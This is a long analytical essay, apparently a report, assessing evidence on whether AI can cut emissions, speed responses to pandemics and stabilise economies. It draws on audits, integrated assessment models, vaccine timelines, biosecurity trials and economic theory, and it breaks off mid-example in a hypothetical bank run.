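Some of the references were very weak. Google had claimed for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. An IEA statement that AI tools can avoid up to half of construction waste came from the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no evidence.

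Google linked its solar mapping tool to 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024. That figure includes all the emissions the rooftop panels avoided, even though many of the homeowners would have bought panels without the tool. It should count only the panels that exist because of the tool.

The audit also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned traditional, predictive AI rather than generative AI. The other four came from a 2023 Microsoft document, and Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. A predictive model is usually small and does one job, such as estimating tomorrow's wind from weather data or spotting deforestation in satellite images. Generative AI produces new text, images or video, and the large chatbots need enormous amounts of computing to train and run. In scenarios for 2030 by the energy company Schneider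 Electric, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face likewise says in The News International that the AI that is good for the planet is often predictive or "old-school."

So companies could have most of the documented benefits without most of the electricity use, and the benefits can't excuse that use. This argument is strong, although the 97 percent depends partly on definitions. Joshi counted generative models with a narrow purpose as traditional, including a model that proposes chemical structures and a chatbot trained only on climate reports. That is reasonable if the question is electricity use, but it excludes some of the most promising tools from the generative category.

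A coalition of environmental groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., commissioned and published the audit, according to the Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). These groups have a cause to promote, but the full list of claims is public, so anyone can check the coding. A more serious limit is that a claim without a citation can still be true. Joshi also left the IEA's and Stern's calculations out of the coding, so his count is not enough to support his conclusion that savings of billions of tonnes lack a credible basis. The audit also can't refute hopes like Altman's, which are about future systems. But it does show that nearly all of today's listed successes came from small models doing narrow jobs, which makes them poor evidence for those hopes.

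### How Ye, Tol and Wang put AI into a climate model

The estimates so far add up the emissions savings from particular uses of AI. If AI also makes the whole economy grow faster, there will be more factories, flights and air conditioners, and these may emit more than those uses save. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) try to include both effects in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*.

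They extend DICE, the best-known integrated assessment model. Such models join the economy and the climate to compare policies. In DICE, machines and labor produce output, and production causes emissions. The emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later output. An imaginary planner divides what is left among consumption, investment and cutting emissions to make people as well off as possible over time.

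The new version adds a separate AI sector with its own capital, such as data centers and chips. AI can speed up innovation across the economy and can automate work, so that more of production depends on machines. Emissions are

*E* = (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × (*σ* × *K* + *s* × *A*),

where *K* is ordinary capital, *A* is AI capital, and *σ* and *s* are the emissions per dollar of each. The share *μ* is what climate policy removes, at a cost. The share *Ω* is what AI applications remove for free. A growing AI sector raises *A* directly and raises *K* by making the economy richer, both of which add emissions, while a larger *Ω* subtracts them. Ye and colleagues set *Ω* so that AI applications save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the IEA's estimate and Stern's.

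The model covers two possible futures, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communication technology (ICT) did, and one in which it sets off something like a new industrial revolution. Both runs assume weak climate policy, with a world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5 percent a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100.

| | Standard DICE | ICT-like AI | Industrial-revolution-like AI |
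|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming added by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Cut in carbon intensity needed to cancel AI's added emissions | – | 28% | 90% |

In the ICT-like case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and general economic growth adds 12.8 billion. The total rises by only 14.4 billion, so AI applications must be saving about 8 billion. In the faster case, computing adds 40.4 billion and growth adds 21.2 billion, while AI applications save roughly 12 billion. Warming reaches 4.2°C in that case.

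The computing figures are probably too high. Ye and colleagues start the AI sector at 220 million tonnes, a number they take from studies of all data center work, not just AI. It is about three to seven times de Vries-Gao's estimate for AI in 2025, though part of the gap may be because Ye and colleagues include equipment manufacturing. But even subtracting all emissions from computing would leave the ICT-like case at about 66 billion tonnes and the faster one at about 71 billion, both above the 61.8 billion without the AI boom. In this model, running every data center on clean power would not be enough to make AI good for the climate, because the growth AI causes adds more emissions than AI saves.

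The model's baseline warming is also high, at about 3.4°C by 2100 without the AI boom, whereas the Energy Transitions Commission thinks current trajectories lead to about 2.5°C. Extra growth does less harm in a world already switching to clean energy, because each extra dollar of output produces fewer emissions.

### What an optimal carbon tax changes

The results are very different when the planner can set the carbon tax that makes people best off overall. In the ICT-like case, that tax is $105 a tonne in 2050 and $291 in 2100, somewhat lower than in standard DICE, because AI also helps people cope with warming. In the faster case, the tax reaches $557 and net emissions fall to zero by 2100, while 23 percent of emissions would still remain in standard DICE.

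Under weak policy, the climate costs of AI cancel about a fifth of its economic gains in the ICT-like case and a quarter in the faster case. With the optimal tax, they cancel 3.6 percent and 1.1 percent respectively. AI therefore produces a net gain in the model even under weak policy, but the model treats the whole world as a single household, so it can't show how the gains and climate damage are distributed.

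The tax also makes data centers a better investment, because it prevents climate damage that would lower the return on them along with everything else. In the faster case, a policy that keeps warming below 2°C raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1 to 12.7 percent of output. This contradicts the idea, which Huang's remarks suggest, that a country must choose between climate policy and AI. This result doesn't show whether governments would adopt such a tax.

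### What if AI produces an energy breakthrough?

In the model, AI plays only a modest role in clean energy. Savings from AI applications grow with the AI sector but level off. Other improvements in carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output, follow a fixed schedule however fast research moves, and AI never lowers the cost of cutting emissions. This simplification is defensible in the ICT-like case but odd in the industrial-revolution case, where AI more than doubles the growth rate, partly by speeding up innovation, yet brings no extra progress in batteries or solar cells.

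Ye and colleagues partly test the assumption by calculating how large the free savings would have to be to cancel AI's added emissions, which gives the cuts of 28 and 90 percent in the table. Spread evenly over the 25 years to 2050, a 28 percent cut means an extra improvement of about 1.3 percent a year, and a 90 percent cut almost 9 percent a year. They note that Sweden, with its effective carbon taxes, took 4 years to achieve a decline comparable to the smaller cut and 26 years to achieve one comparable to the larger. The smaller cut therefore seems achievable with good but ordinary innovation, while the larger would require the whole world to match Sweden's record over a quarter of a century.

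A breakthrough could also work through prices. In DICE the cost of avoiding one more tonne rises steeply with the share already avoided, up to the price of a technology that can replace fossil fuels completely. Companies cut emissions until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, which gives

share avoided = (tax / price of full replacement)^(1/1.6).

In an example with invented prices, a weak tax is $40 a tonne and a full replacement costs $400 a tonne, so companies avoid 24 percent of emissions. If AI lowers the replacement's price to $100, they avoid 56 percent under the same tax, and at $40 they avoid all emissions. A large enough breakthrough could therefore overturn the result, even under weak policy. This is the optimists' strongest argument, and the study contains no answer to it.

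But the formula describes an economy that has had time to adjust. Even if clean energy became cheap, existing plants and vehicles would take time to replace. Cheap clean energy would also encourage activities that use a lot of energy, which is harmless only where the extra energy is clean too. Nobody yet knows how likely such a breakthrough is or when it would come. The study is best read as a calculation of what happens if AI speeds up the economy much more than it speeds up clean energy.

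### The energy needed to take CO2 out of the air

If emissions fall too late, people could in principle remove CO2 afterward. Here physics sets a limit that no amount of intelligence can lower. CO2 makes up only about 428 of every million molecules of air, and separating such a thin mixture takes energy. For an ideal machine that collects pure CO2, the least work per mole (a standard count of molecules) is

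*R* × *T* × ln(1/*x*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *x* the fraction of the air that is CO2. At 25°C this comes to about 19,200 joules. A tonne of CO2 contains about 22,700 moles, so the minimum is roughly 120 kilowatt-hours a tonne.

Removing 10 billion tonnes a year, less than a quarter of current emissions, would therefore take at least 1,200 terawatt-hours. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so an ideal machine would need about 4 percent of it.

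Real machines need far more energy. The main designs use about 1,500 to 2,650 kilowatt-hours a tonne, mostly as heat, according to a 2022 IEA review. At that rate, capturing 10 billion tonnes would take 15,000 to 26,500 terawatt-hours, equivalent to 50 to 85 percent of the electricity the world now generates. Fans must move a great deal of air because a tonne of CO2 is spread through some 1.3 million cubic meters of it, and the material that captures the gas must usually be heated to release it.

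AI could help by finding materials that bind CO2 firmly enough to capture it but release it with little heat. If such materials cut the energy needed to 500 kilowatt-hours a tonne, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take about 16 percent of the world's current electricity, which is a huge amount but no longer an implausible one. Removal on that scale would still require factories to build the machines and somewhere to store the gas.

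Anyone who puts off mitigation has to count on removing carbon dioxide later to undo the extra warming. According to the Global Carbon Project, novel removal methods, meaning everything except conventional ones such as planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions a year. That is about 2 million tonnes. Reaching 10 billion tonnes a year would take around twelve doublings, or 24 years if capacity doubled every two years. After that, if removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it, it would take close to two decades at full capacity to undo 0.1°C, the amount that AI adds in the milder of the two futures above.

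### Where AI could make a difference

AI is already useful for discovering materials, though laboratory work remains the slow step. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in January 2025, proposes crystals with properties that the user requests. A laboratory in Shenzhen, working with MatterGen's developers, made one of the proposed materials, and its stiffness came within 20 percent of the target. This kind of work could produce a better battery or a better material for capturing CO2, but the material would also have to survive years of use and be cheap to manufacture, which MatterGen does not test.

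Fusion, which would generate power by joining light atoms, will take longer because no commercial plant exists. In 2025 researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and their partners trained a model to calculate which parts of a fusion machine's inner wall are sheltered from the hottest plasma. The model takes milliseconds to do what took a conventional program about half an hour. Designers can now compare many more shapes, but they still have to build a machine to learn whether it produces useful power.

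Results come sooner where AI makes better use of existing equipment. Grid operators limit how much current a power line carries partly because they don't know exactly how hot the line is. The IEA estimates that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines, which would let more wind and solar power reach customers without the long wait for new lines. This may be AI's most practical contribution to mitigation in the next few years, since it eases one of the delays that new inventions normally don't shorten.

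Weather forecasting has advanced the furthest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model in its daily service in February 2025. The center says the model is up to 20 percent better than its physics-based system on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators keep fewer gas plants on standby.

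AI forecasts also help people adapt to climate change. In the summer of 2025, the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. Farmers can act on these forecasts without new infrastructure if they have a phone and some reason to trust the message.

Ye and colleagues estimate that 3°C of warming would cause damage equal to 3.12 percent of economic output, which AI could reduce to 1.81 percent at best. They assume that AI achieves half of this reduction by 2050. In their ICT-like scenario with weak policy, adaptation lowers the lasting loss of consumption from AI's added warming from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. In the industrial-revolution scenario, adaptation lowers the loss only from 25.7 to 23.2 percent, while the optimal carbon tax alone lowers it to 2.5 percent.

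## Could AI prevent or end pandemics?

Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines in two days, then spent most of a year making it, testing it and getting it authorized, so even instant design would barely have shortened the wait. AI can do more before an outbreak, by helping researchers prepare for viruses that have not yet spread among people. It can also do more in the first weeks of an outbreak, when a few days' warning makes a large difference.

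### Detecting and identifying a new disease

A response can't begin until someone notices the outbreak. AI helps by searching case reports and genetic sequences on a scale that people can't match. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes software that looks for odd patterns in surveillance data. It also describes VISTA, a system that identifies viruses more likely to jump between species, so scientists know which ones to watch.

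The minimum time depends on people and samples, because software can't flag an infection that no clinic has recorded. The Covid-19 outbreak began in early December 2019, but scientists did not identify the new coronavirus until 7 January 2020, and the Chinese authorities shared its genetic sequence on 11 January. Vaccine designers therefore couldn't start until about five weeks into the outbreak. If infections double every three days, as in the earlier illustration, a warning one week sooner leaves a fifth as many infections to deal with. A modest improvement in detection could help more than a huge one in vaccine design, if officials act on the warning.

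Doctors also need a test for the new disease. AI can suggest which part of the virus a test should look for, but developers need samples from patients to check that the test works. In a 2025 assessment by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat and two partners, more than 90 percent of stakeholders named access to samples as a critical constraint.

### The timeline of the first Covid-19 vaccines

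The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first to win emergency authorization on the strength of a large efficacy trial. British regulators authorized it on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the sequence became available, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days, and the company published exact dates for the early steps in Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020). With CEPI's dates for the later ones, the whole timeline looks like this:

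| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 7–24 February | 17 |
| Preparing to give the first dose | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| Early trials (Phases I and II) | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial (Phase III) and authorization | 27 July–18 December | 144 |

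The early trials check safety, dose and immune response. Phase III compares people who get the vaccine with people who get a placebo, and it can't finish until enough of them have fallen ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15,000 people receive the placebo, one in a thousand of them falls ill each week, and the researchers need about 150 cases. They would have to wait ten weeks, or two weeks if people fell ill five times as often.

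Better forecasts can shorten this wait a little. AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in South Africa and Brazil because cases were low in the Northern Hemisphere and it expected them to rise there. Immunity also takes time to develop. Moderna's first trial gave two doses 28 days apart, and researchers normally allow another two to three weeks for a full response.

### What instant design would have saved

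If an AI had designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine as soon as the virus's genetic sequence arrived, it would have saved two of the 342 days that passed before American regulators authorized the vaccine. They could have authorized it on 16 December 2020 instead of 18 December.

AI saved more time in cleaning trial data, a much duller job. Before researchers can analyze a trial, they have to find and correct errors in its records, which typically takes three to six weeks. Pfizer used AI to do this as the data came in and finished 22 hours after the last cases were entered, according to CEPI. That saved ten to twenty times as much time as instant design. Vaccine developers also cut about twelve months of idle time between steps to less than three weeks, mostly by letting teams make decisions without waiting for several layers of management.

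Some countries also saved months by changing the evidence that regulators required. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July 2020, a week after its Phase III trial began and 133 days before Britain authorized Pfizer's. Russia authorized Sputnik V before its Phase III trial started. Both countries relied on data about safety and immune response, so people received these vaccines before anyone knew how well they prevented disease.

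But Covid-19 was an easy case for vaccine designers, so the two-day figure understates what AI could contribute in another pandemic. Years of work on SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had already taught researchers which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna also had a platform that needed only a new genetic sequence. Researchers facing a virus from a less familiar family might need years to find a workable design. They have been looking for an effective HIV vaccine for four decades. If AI could find designs for such viruses, it would save much more than two days, although nobody can say how much more until it succeeds.

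### The goal of a vaccine in 100 days

CEPI wants a vaccine to be ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days after a new threat is recognized. For Covid-19, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020, counting from the release of the virus's genetic sequence.

CEPI estimates that developers could cut the time to about 250 to 300 days by combining the best existing methods, if they had already worked on a related virus. To reach 100 days, they would instead spend about five weeks adapting a prototype vaccine, eight weeks testing it and one week obtaining approval. Regulators would authorize it for the people at greatest risk once it produced a good immune response, and researchers would collect evidence of efficacy during the rollout. Most of the time saved therefore comes from preparation and a different standard of evidence. CEPI says regulators must evaluate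 the safety risks of that standard beforehand.

AI fits this plan well because much of the intellectual work comes before the outbreak. It could help design prototypes for whole families of viruses and find early signs in the blood that a vaccine will protect people. The five weeks of adaptation would still be tight, since Moderna needed 42 days just to make, test and ship its first batch after finishing the design.

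Even a vaccine delivered on schedule would need help from other measures. In a hypothetical outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every week, infections reach about 1.6 million after fourteen weeks. If testing and isolation slow the doubling to every two weeks, they reach only 12,800. *The Lancet Global Health* published an estimate of what a 100-day Covid-19 vaccine could have achieved, which CEPI announced under the title *100 days to save eight million lives*. Any such estimate depends heavily on how quickly people could have received the doses.

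In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas." Its chair, Mona Nemer, worries most about the growing gap between what science can do and what political and financial systems allow. Funding for research on treatments fell by 63 percent in the 2023 financial year and by another 39 percent in 2024, to less than a quarter of its 2022 level. AI may produce more candidate drugs, but trials of those drugs would still need funding.

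### Manufacture, distribution and uptake

Developers can expand production before they know whether a vaccine works, as AstraZeneca did in the early summer of 2020, but they need money they can afford to lose. Machine learning already helps make vaccines more stable and easier to manufacture. The minimum production time depends on factories, raw materials and quality checks. Keeping factories staffed and ready between pandemics would shorten it, and the main obstacle is deciding who pays for that.

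COVAX, the international program for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, ran into problems that had little to do with science. It lacked money for early doses, and export bans held up its suppliers, so deliveries were slower than planned. According to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, COVAX eventually delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries and saved an estimated 2.7 million lives in low- and middle-income countries. AI could have predicted where doses would do the most good, but it could not have lifted an export ban. People who distrust the authorities may also refuse a vaccine once it arrives.

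### The record of AI tools during Covid-19

In 2020, hospitals needed help diagnosing covid-19 and predicting which patients would become seriously ill. Researchers built hundreds of prediction tools, from simple scores to AI systems that read lung scans. By the spring, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had reviewed 66 of them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020). They found a high or unclear risk of bias in every one, so the reported accuracy was probably too high, and they recommended none for use.

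Some of the faults were basic. One model for predicting severe illness in children achieved a perfect score, but its developers tested it on the same 105 children they had used to build it, only eight of whom were severely ill. Another model scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Its test compared scans of Covid-19 patients in China with scans of other people in the United States, so the model could have scored well by telling the two countries' scanners apart.

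The final update, covering studies up to February 2021, was only a little more encouraging. Of the 606 prognostic models and validations that Wynants and colleagues examined, 545 had a high risk of bias and only 29 a low one. Among the sounder studies, models scored 0.77 to 0.93 when first developed but 0.56 to 0.78 when researchers tested existing models on new patients. A handful, including the British QCovid models, performed adequately. By then the reviewers had stopped following diagnostic models because ordinary tests for the virus had become widely available.

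AI had at least one notable success in drug discovery, which the review did not cover. In February 2020 the London company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment, and large trials later showed that it reduced deaths. Finding new uses for existing drugs is an especially promising use of AI in a pandemic because doctors already know a good deal about the drugs' safety and factories already make them, though the baricitinib trials still took many months.

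In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance asking companies to show that an AI model is credible for its particular use and to disclose its training data (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). The guidance addresses some of the faults that Wynants and colleagues found, but it applies to decisions about drugs, not to the software hospitals use to sort patients.

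### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is among the most advanced drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein to target and to design the molecule. The company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, compared with the three or four years Singh considers normal.

In a twelve-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 62.3 milliliters, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* (2024). The result is promising, but the trial was small and had four groups. Insilico began a Phase III trial in September 2026 with 320 patients, who will each be treated for 52 weeks. It should end in late 2029, according to City News Service's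 *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). This trial alone will take more than three years, which is longer than the perhaps two years that AI saved at the beginning.

As of early February 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug designed entirely by AI, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline*. Generate Biomedicines (2026) has an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma in two Phase III trials, which follow patients for 52 weeks. Trials of a pandemic drug could be much shorter, because patients with an acute infection usually recover or die within weeks.

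AI would save more time if its drugs failed less often. Only about 12 percent of drug candidates that enter human trials are approved, and that rate has changed little in decades. A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, well above the industry average, but only 40 percent passed Phase II, about the same as other drugs. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported that 45 percent of candidates from AI-focused companies now advance from Phase II, compared with 29 percent across the industry. The samples are still small, and companies also consider their finances when deciding whether to advance a drug. Insilico's co-chief executive says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

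Some companies now simulate whole trials with virtual patients. The start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out and got five of the first six right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Publishing predictions in advance is a much better test than most Covid-19 models faced. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11 percent of the time, so showing that the method works will take many more predictions.

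The vaccine progress that the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports is mainly tools and predictions. The most concrete example is VaxSeer, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that chooses strains for the yearly flu vaccine. Its choices outperformed the World Health Organization's in nine of ten past seasons. Picking strains of a familiar virus is a narrower task than designing a vaccine against a new one, but better picks could prevent a lot of illness every winter.

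### Could AI help someone cause a pandemic?

The knowledge that helps a vaccine designer could also help someone who wants to spread disease. AI companies and governments list this misuse among the most important emerging risks. Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

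In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

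Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. With only nine successes in all, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the difficulty lay in the manual work.

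The trial is reassuring only about beginners using models from mid-2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, and someone with laboratory training might get more out of them because they would already have the practical skills. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

### Would AI help defenders more than attackers?

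An essay in Persuasion argues that the same AI that could design a deadly virus could also rapidly produce a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine against all such threats. This may be true of the design, but even if AI made design instant for both sides, defenders would still need time to prove that the vaccine is safe, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, while a contagious virus spreads by itself.

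Defenders outnumber attackers and can work openly. They can also do much of their slow work in advance, which is the idea behind the 100-day plan. Better ventilation and faster testing work against many different viruses, including ones nobody has foreseen. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether governments pay for these defenses before they need them, and the recent cuts weaken the case for optimism.

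Developers can also restrict access to the AI tools themselves. Almost one in four of the most advanced biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse, according to assessments cited by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. The Secretariat recommends managed access, which would let legitimate researchers use a tool while keeping it from others. Such controls would give defenders more time, but only if developers in many countries adopted them, because the more than 1,100 biological AI systems identified in the same assessments are spread across 76 countries.

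Showing whether AI helps attackers or defenders more would require evidence about both, and that evidence is missing. To measure the benefit to attackers, researchers would need to repeat the novice trial with current models and more participants, and find a safe way to test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training. For defenders, researchers could have teams rehearse the whole response using a harmless virus they had not seen before, give only some of them AI, and measure how long each team takes to get from the first sample to a tested batch of vaccine.

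## Could AI keep the economy stable?

Economic instability includes bank runs, like the one in Merton's example, as well as bubbles, recessions and mass job loss. In a bubble, investors pay far more for shares or houses than the likely income from them justifies, until prices collapse. A recession is a broad fall in output that usually lasts months or years. Mass job loss often accompanies a recession, but a new technology could also cause it while output grows.

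An AI could try to predict economic crises, advise governments how to respond, or control decisions such as lending and production. To predict a recession, it needs good data and a model of how the economy normally behaves. To give good advice, it must also know how people would react to a policy that nobody has tried. To control the economy, it would need to track millions of changing local conditions. AI already helps somewhat with short-term forecasts, but nobody has shown that it can predict how a real economy would respond to a new policy, or that it can run an economy.

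### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic objection to central control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that nobody has all the facts about people's preferences and available resources in one place. If a planning board did, he conceded, its problem would be one of pure logic. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle this week. The people on the spot know these details, but statisticians lose them because they have to combine items that differ in location and quality.

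Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economize. They don't need to know which of the two happened, and most of them never find out.

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translated 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) adds that competition partly creates the knowledge it uses. Nobody knows in advance which goods are scarce or how valuable they are. A cook may have a talent that she couldn't describe to a ministry, and may not learn that it is worth anything until customers offer to pay for it. If a planner copied all the market's knowledge and then abolished the market, that knowledge would therefore soon be out of date.

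This argument is strong against an AI that replaces markets, but much weaker against one that advises a central bank, which sets an interest rate and not the prices of individual goods such as tin. It is also better at explaining how prices respond to scarcity than at explaining bubbles, in which prices rise largely because buyers expect them to keep rising.

### Could AI collect the knowledge that planners lacked?

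The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have long argued that modern computers could do the calculations that planning requires. That answers the objection about logic, which Hayek had already set aside. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also address the harder part in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), arguing that AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and lets the office process far more data at once. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

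Their model compares central control with control by *N* local managers. Let λ be the number of times more productive a manager's effort becomes when the head office coordinates everyone's assets. Let α be the fraction of a manager's productivity that remains without the head office, and *K* the number of managers whose assets the office can keep track of. If the managers are alike, central control is sure to do better when

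λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For example, with 100 managers and an α of 0.2, an office that can keep track of only 10 of them meets this condition only if coordination makes effort about 12 times as productive. If AI lets the office keep track of all 100, coordination needs to make effort only about 1.2 times as productive.

But the model describes the inside of a company. Walmart buys and sells at prices it only partly controls, so its success doesn't show that a planner could do without markets. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that the model applies to command economies. He also points out that AI could decentralize knowledge, for example by giving the owner of one restaurant the forecasting skills of a large chain.

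Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly. That would be a major limitation for an AI meant to keep the economy stable, because it would have to handle those periods.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023; also in Addis Fortune, 2026) thinks AI may have changed how Hayek's argument applies for a different reason. He accepts that even an all-powerful language model might not capture knowledge that never enters statistics. But a few huge companies lead AI development, and their business is centralizing information. Markets may therefore become worse at using dispersed knowledge, even if planners never become good at it.

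### The Lucas critique

An AI that only gives advice faces a different obstacle. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticized the practice of estimating how an economy behaves from past data and then using the result to compare new policies. Such models have the form

next year's economy = *F*(*y*, *x*, *θ*, *e*),

where *y* is the state of the economy now, *x* is policy, *e* is random shocks and *θ* is a set of numbers that describe how people behave. The adviser estimates *θ* and then tries out different values of *x*. Lucas objected that people choose their behavior partly in response to policy, so *θ* changes when the policy does.

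His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output rises half a percent above its trend for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If they expect 2 percent and inflation reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend that year. Holding inflation at 6 percent would raise output 2 percent above trend, but only until people came to expect 6 percent. Output would then return to trend, with inflation still at 6 percent. An adviser who saw only the past relationship between inflation and output might wrongly conclude that the gain would be permanent.

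More data from the years of 2 percent inflation would not reveal the mistake. A better method of finding patterns in those data would not reveal it either, unless the method also modeled how people form expectations. Short-term forecasts are mostly unaffected, because policy and behavior usually change little within a few months.

Lucas thought people respond more predictably when governments follow announced rules that everyone understands. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens respond "must take the latter into their confidence." That would be difficult for a government relying on an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. Lucas also saw no theoretical reason why policy makers who decide case by case could not outperform fixed rules, but he thought data could never establish that they would. A superintelligent central banker might likewise do better than any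 rule without anyone being able to verify this in advance.

### The AI Economist experiments

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), a group based at the software company Salesforce, tried to avoid the problem raised by the Lucas critique by letting people's reactions develop inside a simulation. Artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, learning by trial and error to earn as much as they can after tax without working too hard. An artificial tax authority learns at the same time as it sets a rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally. It tries to maximize a measure of social welfare that the researchers chose.

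The learned taxes scored 16 percent higher than a tax schedule based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez on a measure that combines equality with productivity. When human participants recruited online replaced the simulated workers, the learned taxes did only about as well as Saez's on that measure, but they did better on another that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

A second paper with the same main title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), first tested the system on a simple economy where theory gives the best tax, and the system found it. The team then simulated a more complex economy over ten tax years. With four workers, the learned taxes beat Saez's by 8 percent on the measure weighted toward low incomes and by 12 percent on equality combined with productivity. In both papers, the learned taxes performed well even though the workers had learned to avoid tax.

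Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to every tax the system tries. This is true inside the simulation, but a government would also need to know that real people adapt in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and could change if people respond in ways the model leaves out. The simulated workers can't emigrate or lobby the government. The simulation also has no banks, so it can't test whether AI could prevent a financial crisis. The 2021 paper warns against applying its conclusions to any real economy.

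### A correct forecast that causes a bank run

Even if an AI gives no advice, it can change the economy by publishing forecasts, because people react to them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction and publish a prediction that matches the resulting outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind, but that these are not always desirable.

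An invented example shows why. A bank holds $100 million in deposits, keeps $20 million in cash and has lent out the rest, which it can't recover quickly. Some of its loans are going bad. An AI that everyone trusts calculates, correctly, that the bank has a 30 percent chance of failing within three months if the AI publishes nothing. Each depositor will withdraw their money if the published risk exceeds a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent. If the AI published a risk of just 10 percent, depositors would therefore withdraw a fifth of the money, which is all the cash the bank has.

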